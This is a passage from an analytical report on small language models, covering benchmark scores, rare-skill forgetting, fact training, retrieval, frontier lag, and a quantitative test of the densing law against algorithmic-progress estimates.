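VibeThinker-3B shows how good a small model can become at mathematics and coding while its knowledge lags behind. The Chinese company Sina Weibo built it from a 3-billion-parameter Alibaba coding model (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *VibeThinker-3B*). The company trained that model on solutions written by larger models, then applied reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and science. The table compares its scores with those of another small model and three of the largest open models. LiveCodeBench and OJBench both test competition programming.

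| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 38.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 62.0% | 23.5% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 80.8% | 48.4% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8% | 85.5% | 55.0% | 86.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3% | 85.0% | 54.7% | 87.6% |

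On AIME 2026, VibeThinker-3B matches three models more than 200 times its size. Those models are mixtures of experts, so the difference in parameters used per token is much smaller, and AIME is close to saturation at these scores. VibeThinker-3B has caught up less in hard programming. On OJBench, where all the scores are lower, it trails the large models by 10 to 16 points, even though a program can check the answers on both benchmarks.

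To check for contamination, Xu and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B on problems from eight LeetCode programming contests held between April 25 and May 31, 2026. The model made four attempts at each of 32 problems, and 123 of its 128 programs passed all the hidden tests, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2 and 111 for Claude Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that VibeThinker-3B was not reproducing leaked solutions, though it may have been trained on similar problems. The contests are less reliable for ranking models, since GLM-5 passed only 98 of the 128 but leads VibeThinker-3B by 16 points on OJBench.

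Xu and colleagues explain the shortfall on GPQA Diamond with a hypothesis much like Li's. They propose that reasoning about checkable problems relies on a compact set of operations, such as searching, testing constraints and correcting errors, while broad knowledge needs many parameters to cover many separate facts. One of their experiments supports this hypothesis. The model attempted each problem 32 times, checked the main claims in each attempt, and chose the best-supported answer. This raised its score on HMMT, a mathematics contest, from 89.3% to 95.4%, but its GPQA Diamond score only from 70.2% to 72.9%. Repeated attempts can correct reasoning errors but can't supply facts the model lacks, which would explain the smaller gain on GPQA Diamond.

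Qwen3.5-4B has only a billion more parameters than VibeThinker-3B but scores six points higher on GPQA Diamond, so size cannot fully explain VibeThinker-3B's lower score. VibeThinker-3B began as a coding model and its later training concentrated on mathematics and programming, so it may have seen less science than a general model.

Xu and colleagues also classify GPQA Diamond as a knowledge test, whereas Li treats it as a reasoning test and finds that small models improve faster on it than on any of the other three. Both are partly right, since a chemistry question may require a fact about a reagent and then several steps of deduction. Better reasoning can also make up for some missing facts by ruling out wrong options. The distinction between facts and procedures is therefore clearer for parts of a question than for whole tests.

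### How small models lose rare skills

Compression should make a skill cheap to store even if it is rare in the training text, yet small models often fail to learn rare skills. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trace this to competition between tasks during training. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who surveyed training-token ratios.)

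They began with a simplified mathematical model that has room for a fixed number of features, where a feature is a pattern that helps with one task. The usefulness of a feature is

u = π × λ,

where π is the frequency of the task in the data and λ is how much the feature improves performance on it. Training fills the available room with the most useful features.

Suppose, for example, one task makes up 99% of the data and another 1%, and in both tasks the features have λ = 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The best feature of the rare task has a usefulness of 0.01. The ninth feature of the common task has a usefulness of 0.99/81, or about 0.012, and the tenth has 0.0099. A model with room for nine features therefore uses all nine for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A model with room for ten starts to learn the rare task. More training does not help the smaller model, because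 the common task would still displace anything the model learned about the rare one.

Each example of a rare task shifts a model's parameters slightly towards solving it. A small model still makes errors on common tasks, and the updates that correct them change the same parameters, undoing the shift before another rare example arrives. A large model has mostly learned the common tasks, so updates from those tasks are weak and the shifts from rare examples accumulate.

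Huang and colleagues tested this on real text with OLMo models of 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They added two artificial tasks that used 100 arbitrary tokens as symbols. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order, and the other was to add them in modular arithmetic, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each task has 10,000 possible examples, and they kept half out of training to test whether a model had learned the rule. Task examples appeared in training at frequencies from about 1,000 per batch, the group of texts used for one update, down to one every ten batches.

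Only the larger models learned the rarer versions. They also answered held-out examples correctly, so they had learned the rule and not just memorized the training half. For modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often got held-out examples right.

Another experiment kept the total number of examples constant but changed their spacing. The models saw one example in every batch, or 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Performance got worse as the gaps grew, which supports the forgetting explanation.

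The team also measured the direction in which each update moved a set of parameters important for the comparison task. They scored its similarity to the task's direction, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text pushed these parameters along the task's direction almost at random, with an average similarity of 0.10 and a spread of 0.09. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was below 0.0001 and the spread was 0.02. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the larger model's learning much less.

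The experiments give strong evidence for the mechanism in very small models. Its importance in models of 3 to 10 billion parameters is less certain, because the largest model tested had 4 billion and the team did not study overtrained models, although most small models are now overtrained. The team also presents forgetting as one cause among several. Large models may also learn more from each example or represent rules that small ones cannot.

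The mechanism may also explain why VibeThinker-3B did so well. Competition mathematics is rare on the web, but post-training can temporarily make it the model's most common task. A developer who knows which skill is missing can supply enough examples of it. This is harder for the many rare skills that nobody has listed or whose results a program cannot check.

### Drilling facts into a small model

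The same remedy works for facts, at least within a chosen body of text. Lin and colleagues had a model propose ways to study each document, such as paraphrasing it, linking it to other knowledge or writing quiz questions about it, and then generate training text in each of these ways. They call the method Active Reading. Their test used 3,449 SimpleQA questions based on Wikipedia articles, and they trained Llama 3.1 8B on those articles:

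| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Repeating the articles | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The methods based on generated text each used about 4 billion words, so much of the difference between their results came from how varied the text was. Paraphrasing stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to reword an article.

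The articles were about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many, recall of the original facts fell substantially. They largely solved this by using bigger training steps and mixing in more ordinary text. They then generated 1 trillion tokens from all 6 million articles, about 170,000 per article, and used them to train WikiExpert, an 8-billion-parameter model. It outscored Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 50 times its size, on SimpleQA.

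WikiExpert is the strongest evidence against treating recall as fixed by size, because it shows that developers could raise factual density a great deal for one important source. Li's result shows that they have not raised it much in practice, perhaps because the training is expensive and most users can look up an obscure date. Nobody has shown that the method works for the whole web, which contains far more facts than Wikipedia, and any method would eventually reach the limit on bits per parameter.

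### Mixed questions and search tools

Answering many practical questions takes both facts and procedures. Lin and colleagues also used Active Reading to train Llama 3.1 8B on companies' financial reports, then tested it on FinanceBench, a set of questions about those reports. The model was better at recalling facts than at reasoning with them. It scored 66% on questions that only require recalling information from a report, but 27% on the full set, which includes numerical and logical reasoning.

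Medical diagnosis probably also depends on both procedures and facts. A small model could learn from examples with known outcomes how to weigh symptoms and choose the next test. But it can hardly suggest a rare disease it has no record of, however well it reasons. A developer who sees a small model do well on common cases might therefore wrongly expect it to do equally well on rare ones.

A small model can search for the facts it lacks. Search works best when the question names the thing to look up, such as a museum whose opening date the user wants. It is harder in diagnosis, where the missing fact is the name of the disease, although searching for the symptoms may reveal it.

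The model must also make good use of what it finds. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports tests of models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters. Even with the correct passage in front of them, they answered at most 14.6% of the questions they had previously got wrong. An ordinary search system made matters worse overall. At 7 billion parameters, it added 8.0 percentage points on questions the model could not answer alone and took away 51.2 points on those it could. The model could answer 18.5% alone, so the net effect was

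0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B used documents much better, answering 66% of the SimpleQA questions when given the right Wikipedia article. Their grading was more lenient because another model judged the answers, while the retrieval tests required an exact match. Exact matching can reject a correct answer because of its wording, so 14.6% probably understates what small models can do with a good source.

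Size still helped when the model was given the facts. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91% of the same questions with the same articles, though some of its lead may come from post-training, which the 8-billion-parameter version lacked. Small models trained specifically to use search tools may narrow this gap. For a fixed collection of documents, Active Reading was about as good as a perfect search, since the 8-billion-parameter model also scored 66% when it studied the articles first and answered from memory. Search is easier to keep up to date because changing a document does not require retraining the model.

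## How far small models have come since 2023, and whether the trend held

Between 2023 and early 2026, models with up to 10 billion parameters went from chance-level scores on GPQA Diamond to about 80%. The table lists the highest GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro scores among models released in each half-year. Epoch AI collected the scores up to August 2025, mainly from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Most of the later scores are developers' own figures. A dash means no comparable score is available.

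| Released | GPQA Diamond, up to 10 billion | MMLU-Pro, up to 10 billion | GPQA Diamond, 10 to 40 billion | MMLU-Pro, 10 to 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 18% (Mistral 7B) | 25% (Mistral 7B) | – | – |
| Early 2024 | 30% (Llama 3 8B) | 41% (Llama 3 8B) | 36% (Gemma 2 27B) | 57% (Gemma 2 27B) |
| Late 2024 | 26% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 48% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 57.5% (Phi-4) | 71% (Phi-4) |
| Early 2025 | 62.6% (EXAONE Deep 7.8B) | 74% (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B) | 68.9% (Phi-4 Reasoning Plus) | 79.8% (Qwen3-32B) |
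| Late 2025 | 82.2% (Nanbeige4-3B) | 74.0% (Qwen3-4B-2507) | 74% (EXAONE 4.0 32B) | 82% (EXAONE 4.0 32B) |
| Early 2026 | 83.8% (Nanbeige4.1-3B) | 82.5% (Qwen3.5-9B) | 87.8% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 86.2% (Qwen3.6-27B) |
| Late 2026 | – | – | 89.2% (Qwen3.8-27B) | – |

The first three GPQA Diamond scores for small models contain almost no information, because random guessing on the 198 questions can easily produce any score from 19% to 31%. A forecaster at the end of 2024 therefore had no GPQA Diamond trend to extrapolate. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek published R1 and its distilled models, the Korean company LG released EXAONE Deep 7.8B, which scored 62.6%. Scores on MMLU-Pro rose more evenly because even the early models scored well above chance.

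The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has never published its size. In March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 76.2% on the same benchmark for Qwen3.5-4B, which would be about 450 times smaller than GPT-4 if Epoch AI's figure is right.

MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are now nearly saturated for mid-sized models. Qwen stopped reporting MMLU-Pro with Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026. On GPQA Diamond, that model scores only 1.4 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B, released less than four months earlier, and the difference is well within sampling error. But on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, it scores 42.2%, up from 13.3% for Qwen3.6-27B.

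### Checking the developers' scores

Independent tests mostly agree with the developers' scores for mid-sized models. NVIDIA measured Qwen3.6-27B at 86.1% on MMLU-Pro and 86.0% on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen had reported 86.2% and 87.8%. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B at 86% on GPQA Diamond, slightly higher than their developers had reported.

The two figures for Nanbeige models, which the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin develops, are the least certain. Wizwand's *Scientific Reasoning on GPQA Diamond (avg@3)*, a page that collects published results, lists the slightly larger Qwen3-4B-2507 at 67.2% for late 2025, 15 points below Nanbeige4-3B. For the Nanbeige figures to be right, Boss Zhipin would have to be far ahead of other developers. Heavy training may explain some of this lead. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining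 on 23 trillion tokens, about 7,700 per parameter, followed by training on more than 30 million instruction examples.

The 83.8% for Nanbeige4.1-3B may not be strictly comparable. SaylorTwift, in *Add evaluation results for GPQA, HLE*, took it from the developer's description of the model and labeled the test GPQA, without specifying the Diamond set. Forum user BShooter, in *GPQA复现上出现问题* ("Problems reproducing GPQA"), also reported getting only 70 to 75 points each time with a later model, Nanbeige4.2-3B. The developers replied that the published settings do reproduce their score. Until someone independent settles this, safer figures for the best small model are about 67% for late 2025 and about 82%, from Qwen3.5-9B, for early 2026.

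Long reasoning also accounts for part of the record. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, asked the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. It generated 22,276 tokens of reasoning before drawing, and the whole job took 21 minutes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, the model used 160 million tokens on the company's tests, compared with a median of 43 million for similar models. A home user who cuts the reasoning short to save time will get lower scores than those in the table.

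### Frontier lag for models that fit one graphics card

Frontier lag is the time between a frontier model, one of the most capable of any size at a given date, reaching a score and a small model matching it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

To find the largest model that fits on a graphics card, Epoch AI assumed 4-bit storage, which takes about 0.54 bytes per parameter in practice, and set aside memory for 8,000 tokens of text and for the software. This left room for about 28 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 40 billion on the newer RTX 5090. For each test, Epoch AI then fitted one line to the record scores of models within these limits and another to those of frontier models, and calculated the average time between the two lines.

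| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena rating | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags are not independent, because the Intelligence Index averaged several tests, including the other two. The lag is longer on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their own question. This fits Epoch AI's warning that small models tuned to benchmarks may be further behind in real use. However, small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 rating points a year while the frontier gained 80.

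The 40-billion-parameter limit is generous for reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that a 20,000-token output would need about 15 gigabytes of memory for the text instead of 6.6, which leaves room for about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090. Newer designs need less of this memory. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, only one layer in four uses ordinary attention, which stores data for every earlier token.

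Results from 2026 suggest that small models still lag the frontier by an amount within Epoch AI's range. By NVIDIA's measurement, Qwen3.6-27B reached 86% on GPQA Diamond in April 2026. The first frontier model in Epoch AI's data to score that high was xAI's Grok 4, with 87% in July 2025, so the lag was about nine months. Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.7% in March 2026, about eleven months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%. Either lag could be off by several months, because the sampling error is about five points and the frontier sometimes gains that much in a month.

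### The shorter lag of open models of any size

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated a much shorter lag of four months, but for the best open models of any size. Several of these have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, far too many for a home computer. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

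On the same index, a model that fits on a consumer graphics card lags by about ten months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026, close to the 147.3 that OpenAI's o3 scored in April 2025. The lag is again uncertain by several months, because Epoch AI's interval for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151.

Large open models also seem to be catching up faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They took about 16 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview (OpenAI's first reasoning model), and 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the AI agent era.

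These figures don't measure the lag behind the current frontier, because the leading companies had released better models by the time the open ones caught up. Cloutier and colleagues also chose different tests for each era, so the halving depends partly on which tests they chose. There is no sign of a similar halving for models that fit on one card. Their lag was about seven months on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate and about nine in the single comparison from April 2026.

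### How a short lag can leave a large gap

The same lag in months can mean a larger or smaller gap in ability, depending on how fast the frontier is moving. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about as much as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5. Three days after Moonshot's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, 6.6 points higher than Kimi K2.6. The frontier score had risen by that much in about six months, from August 2025 to February 2026.

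Frontier progress also comes in jumps, which make lags look shorter. Gemini 3 Pro scored well above 151.6, so the five-month lag is measured from a model that was already better than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months apart, and at the pace of improvement between them, an 8-point gap is about eight months of progress. A four-month lag therefore understates how far behind open models were.

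The choice of test matters just as much. At Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter size, scores on the DeepSWE programming test tripled in less than four months, while scores on GPQA Diamond barely changed. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for daily use, although the open model Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

### What the densing law predicted for December 2026

The densing law describes how fast the number of parameters needed for a given score falls, so a short lag alone does not confirm it. One way to test the law as a forecast is to start from Gemma-2-9B, which Google released in June 2024 and which was one of the two densest models in the first version of the study.

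By early December 2026, 29.3 months had passed. If density doubled every 3.5 months, that is 8.4 doublings, and the number of parameters needed to match Gemma-2-9B should have fallen to

9 × 10⁹ / 2^(29.3/3.5) ≈ 27 million.

The first version's doubling time of 95 days gives an even smaller model, with about 13.5 million parameters.

A model of either size would be tiny. Qwen3.5-4B's embedding table, which stores 2,560 numbers for each of 248,320 tokens, has 636 million parameters, 23 times as many as the whole predicted model. One of the models that Xiao and colleagues trained to fit their reference curve had 31 million parameters, and they note that most of the models trained for this purpose did no better than guessing on the tests.

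More training text alone could not close the gap between a 27-million-parameter model and Gemma-2-9B. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the smaller model would have a loss 1.25 above the minimum even with unlimited text, compared with about 0.21 for a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens, as Gemma-2-9B was. Nearly all the improvement would have to come from better data and distillation. Storing enough facts would also be a problem, since at 2 bits per parameter the model could hold less than 7 megabytes of them.

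### The smallest model that matches Gemma-2-9B

Epoch AI's data do not include Gemma-2-9B, but two other models from mid-2024 give a good idea of its level. Gemma 2 27B is from the same family and three times as large, so any model that matches it should also match Gemma-2-9B. Llama 3.1 8B is slightly smaller than Gemma-2-9B and came out the following month. The table compares their scores with those Qwen reported for its smallest models with reasoning turned on.

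| Model | Released | Parameters | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 8 billion | 48% | 26% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | April 2025 | 1.7 billion | 56.5% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | March 2026 | 2 billion | 66.5% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | March 2026 | 0.8 billion | 42.3% | 11.9% |

Qwen3-1.7B is the smallest of these models that matches Gemma 2 9B. It comes within half a point of Gemma 2 27B on MMLU-Pro and beats it on GPQA. Qwen3.5-0.8B falls short even of Llama 3.1 8B. Its GPQA score is below chance, probably because it often failed to finish with a valid answer.

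The smallest match is thus about 60 times larger than the law predicted. Going from 9 billion parameters to 1.7 billion is 2.4 halvings, and 2.4 halvings in 29.3 months means a doubling time for density of

29.3 / log₂(9/1.7) ≈ 12 months.

This comparison favors the law, because Qwen3-1.7B reasons before answering and Gemma-2-9B does not. Without reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B scores 40.2% on MMLU-Pro. The smallest model likely to match Gemma-2-9B is then Qwen3.5-2B, at 55.3%, which gives a doubling time of 13.5 months.

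A less prominent developer may have released a smaller model that performs as well, but even one with 0.8 billion parameters would shorten the doubling time only to 8.4 months. Few developers try to build a strong general model with under 100 million parameters, so the test shows what they have achieved rather than what is possible. It is still the right standard because the law is about released models.

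The timing of the match fits the law better. Alibaba released Qwen3-1.7B ten months after Google released Gemma-2-9B, which implies a doubling time of 4.2 months over that period. The law predicted that a model with about 1.2 billion parameters would match Gemma-2-9B by then. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from the 19 months since, when the number of parameters needed for a match should have fallen another 45-fold but apparently did not fall at all.

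### Above 4 billion parameters, the trend roughly held

The law fits larger models much better. Each row of the next table pairs a mid-sized model with a later, smaller one that beat it on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

| Earlier model | Later model | Reduction in size | Months between them | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, September 2024 | Qwen3-4B-2507, July 2025 | 8-fold | 10.4 | 3.5 months |
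| Phi-4 (14 billion), December 2024 | Qwen3-4B-2507, July 2025 | 3.5-fold | 7.6 | 4.2 months |
| Qwen3-32B, April 2025 | Qwen3.5-9B, March 2026 | 3.6-fold | 10.1 | 5.5 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 | Qwen3.5-9B, March 2026 | 3.6-fold | 7.6 | 4.1 months |

In the first two pairs, only the later model reasons before answering. Even without reasoning, Qwen3-4B-2507 scores 69.6% on MMLU-Pro, just below the 70% and 71% of the models it replaced, so this difference matters less than one might expect. In the last two pairs, both models reason.

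These doubling times are probably somewhat too short. The earlier models were among the best of their size but not necessarily the densest of their time, so part of each reduction may come from starting with a model that was larger than it needed to be. The comparison also mixes independent scores for the earlier models with developers' scores for the later ones, and Qwen3.5-9B beats EXAONE 4.0 on MMLU-Pro by only half a point. A doubling time of four to six months would fit this evidence. That is longer than the law predicts, but much closer to its prediction than 12 months is.

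When Xiao and colleagues proposed the law, they illustrated it with a similar pair. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral 7B, roughly matched it with 35% of the parameters. That implies a doubling time of less than three months, so progress may have slowed since then, although a single pair chosen as an example is weak evidence of the earlier rate.

Progress from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 also differed sharply by model size. Qwen3.5-4B beats Qwen3-14B on both tests and nearly matches Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, so it performs like a Qwen3 model at least 3.5 times its size, and perhaps eight times. Qwen3.5-2B scores between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-2507. Interpolating between those two gives it an equivalent size of 2.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, only 1.2 to 1.4 times its own. The law's rate implies a sevenfold increase in capability density over the ten months between the generations.

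The difference is partly an artifact, since scores near the top of a test exaggerate differences in size. The 2-billion-parameter model's gain is also somewhat understated because Qwen3-4B-2507 is an improved version released three months after the original Qwen3. Neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole difference. A very small model lacks room for facts and rare skills, which would explain why improvements in training help it less.

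### Does the law concern only the densest model?

A defender of the law could reply that its formula describes the highest density among open models of all sizes, not progress at a fixed level of ability such as Gemma-2-9B's. If a new 9-billion-parameter model doubles the record density, the law holds, even if nobody can build a model half the size of the old record holder with the same score.

This is a fair reading of the formula, but Xiao and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion. They wrote that within three months a model with half the parameters can match the current state of the art, and that the size needed for a fixed level of performance will fall exponentially. This follows from the formula only if density can be equally high at every size, which is the hypothesis behind the measure. The results for models below 2 billion parameters are evidence against that hypothesis, but they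 do not show that the record for density stopped rising.

The narrower version of the law is hard to test. It predicts a record density of about 1,000 by December 2026, up from about 3. A 27-billion-parameter model with that density would match a reference model with 27 trillion parameters, and no one has trained one anywhere near that size.

Saturation makes the calculation less reliable. Qwen3.8-27B's score of 89.2% on GPQA Diamond has a sampling error of about four points either way. On the invented score curve used earlier to illustrate the method, moving from 85% to 90% multiplied the effective size by about 60. An error of about 60 times in effective size could hide more than a year and a half of growth at the law's rate.

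Newer tests leave more room for improvement but do not suit the method. The reference curve depends on a model's loss on a single written solution to each question, which Xiao and colleagues generated with GPT-4o. A long programming task can have many successful solutions, and the model has to react to errors along the way, so its loss on one written solution would poorly predict whether it succeeds. Tiny reference models would also fail nearly every task.

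Scores on composite indexes are also hard to compare over time, because the indexes' makers keep replacing the tests in them. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, a score of 37 on its Intelligence Index. In December, it gave the best open-weights model using fewer than 4 billion parameters per token a score of 11 (*MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters*, 2026). The index must have become much harder, since small models had not become worse.

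The new record holder comes from OpenBMB, a laboratory founded by ModelBest and a Tsinghua research group, the two institutions behind the densing law. It has 15 billion parameters in total and outscores Meta's Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion and was released by August. Muse Glimmer was not the densest model of its time, so this comparison is weak evidence for the law, even though halving the parameter count in about four months would fit it. Qwen3.8-27B, also released by August, is slightly smaller than Muse Glimmer and beats it on every test for which Alibaba lists both scores.

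A better test would take the model with the highest capability density at a given date and check whether one half its size matches it three and a half months later, on tests that neither has saturated. Researchers would need to choose the tests and the way of counting parameters in advance, because both choices can change the result. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* reports that, by Alibaba's figures, Qwen3.6-27B beat the company's two-month-old 397-billion-parameter model on nearly every coding test but scored lower than it on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The larger model is a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters per token, so between the two releases total parameters fell about 15-fold while parameters used per token rose by more than half.

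## Forecasts of training efficiency and model size

The densing law forecasts little except that its trend will continue, which Xiao and colleagues expected "for a considerable period". Research on algorithmic progress provides an independent forecast by measuring how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls. Forecasters made assumptions about that rate years before anyone proposed the densing law. Because training compute depends on model size, each measured or assumed rate also implies how fast models of a given ability should shrink.

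### Early expectations and later measurements

The first measurements came from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The figure depends partly on how much compute AlexNet's training wasted. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes through their images, the gain would have been 30-fold.

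Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two to three years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a much faster rate in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He put progress at about half an order of magnitude a year, which is roughly threefold, or a halving every seven months.

Later measurements support the faster rates. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) put the halving time for image recognition at about nine months, though the interval runs from 3.6 to 25.4 months. Their method also counts gains from better software for running networks on graphics chips, which Hernandez and Brown's method may miss. For language models, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3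 months.

Even the slow end of Epoch AI's interval is faster than Cotra assumed. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute requirement about fivefold, while halving every 8.4 months cuts it about 380-fold. Aschenbrenner's rate is close to Epoch AI's, but Epoch AI had published its estimate three months earlier, so he was mostly extrapolating a trend already measured.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found still faster progress. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which each model has one number and each benchmark has a difficulty. They then related a model's capability to its training compute F:

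capability = k ln F + b.

The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the training recipe is. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, since Meta used nearly the same recipe for every model in a generation. The average estimate was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

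That estimate is very uncertain because k is uncertain. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives fourfold progress a year, while using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much. Their full range runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. Their central estimate was ninefold when they included only the models with the highest b at each date. The ninefold estimate is the better one to compare with the densing law, which also follows record holders.

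Ho and colleagues also tested how well a straight line fitted to frontier capabilities up to September 2024 would have predicted the following year. They chose that date as the worst case for the method. The line slightly underestimates capabilities in that year because developers turned to reasoning models, but a slight miss in the worst case is a fairly good result. In the best fit to the whole period, frontier capabilities grow about twice as fast after spring 2024 as before.

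### From training compute to model size

If a developer always uses r tokens per parameter, then D = rN, and the formula for training compute, C ≈ 6ND, becomes

C = 6rN².

If the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed, compute grows with the square of the model's size. A sixfold fall in compute therefore reduces the parameter count only by a factor of about 2.45 (√6). For example, training a 30-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes 1.08 × 10²³ operations. After a year of sixfold progress, the same ability would take 1.8 × 10²² operations, enough to train a 12.2-billion-parameter model at the same ratio. At this rate, the size needed for a given ability halves every 9.3 months, twice the halving time for compute.

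| Source | Halving time for compute | Halving time for size, same tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, 2020 | 24–36 months | 48–72 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 8.4 months | 17 months |
| Aschenbrenner's rate, 2024 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 4.6 months | 9.3 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |
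| Densing law | 1.75 months | 3.5 months |

As a claim about training efficiency, the densing law would require the compute needed for a given ability to fall 116-fold a year (last row, read from right to left), more than twice the top of Ho and colleagues' range. Anyone who forecast the size of small models from algorithmic progress alone would have expected much slower shrinking than the law describes. That forecast is closer to what developers actually released. Above 4 billion parameters, density doubled every four to six months, still faster than any central estimate in the table. For the smallest models that match Gemma-2-9B, it doubled about every 12 months, somewhat slower than Ho and colleagues' figures imply.

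The conversion assumes that better algorithms save parameters and text equally, but they may not. In its paper, Epoch AI treats the growth of compute efficiency as the sum of two rates, one for parameters and one for data. If the whole sixfold gain came from needing fewer parameters with the same text, model size would halve every 4.6 months. If it all came from needing less text, models could train faster but would not get smaller. Nobody has measured the split well enough to rule out much of this range.

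### What overtraining adds, and for how long

The conversion's larger flaw is that it assumes a constant number of tokens per parameter. Developers trained small models on more and more text, using efficiency gains to reduce model size rather than training compute.

A calculation with the refitted Chinchilla constants shows how much this can add. Suppose algorithms improve sixfold a year, with the gain split equally between parameters and data, and a developer wants to keep matching the 30-billion-parameter model above. The developer can either keep 20 tokens per parameter and let the training compute fall, or keep the compute at 1.08 × 10²³ operations and make the model as small as possible.

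| Years of progress | Size at 20 tokens per parameter | Size at constant compute | Tokens at constant compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 billion | 30 billion | 0.6 trillion |
| 1 | 12.2 billion | 2.9 billion | 6.2 trillion |
| 2 | 5.0 billion | 0.9 billion | 20 trillion |
| 3 | 2.0 billion | 0.3 billion | 53 trillion |

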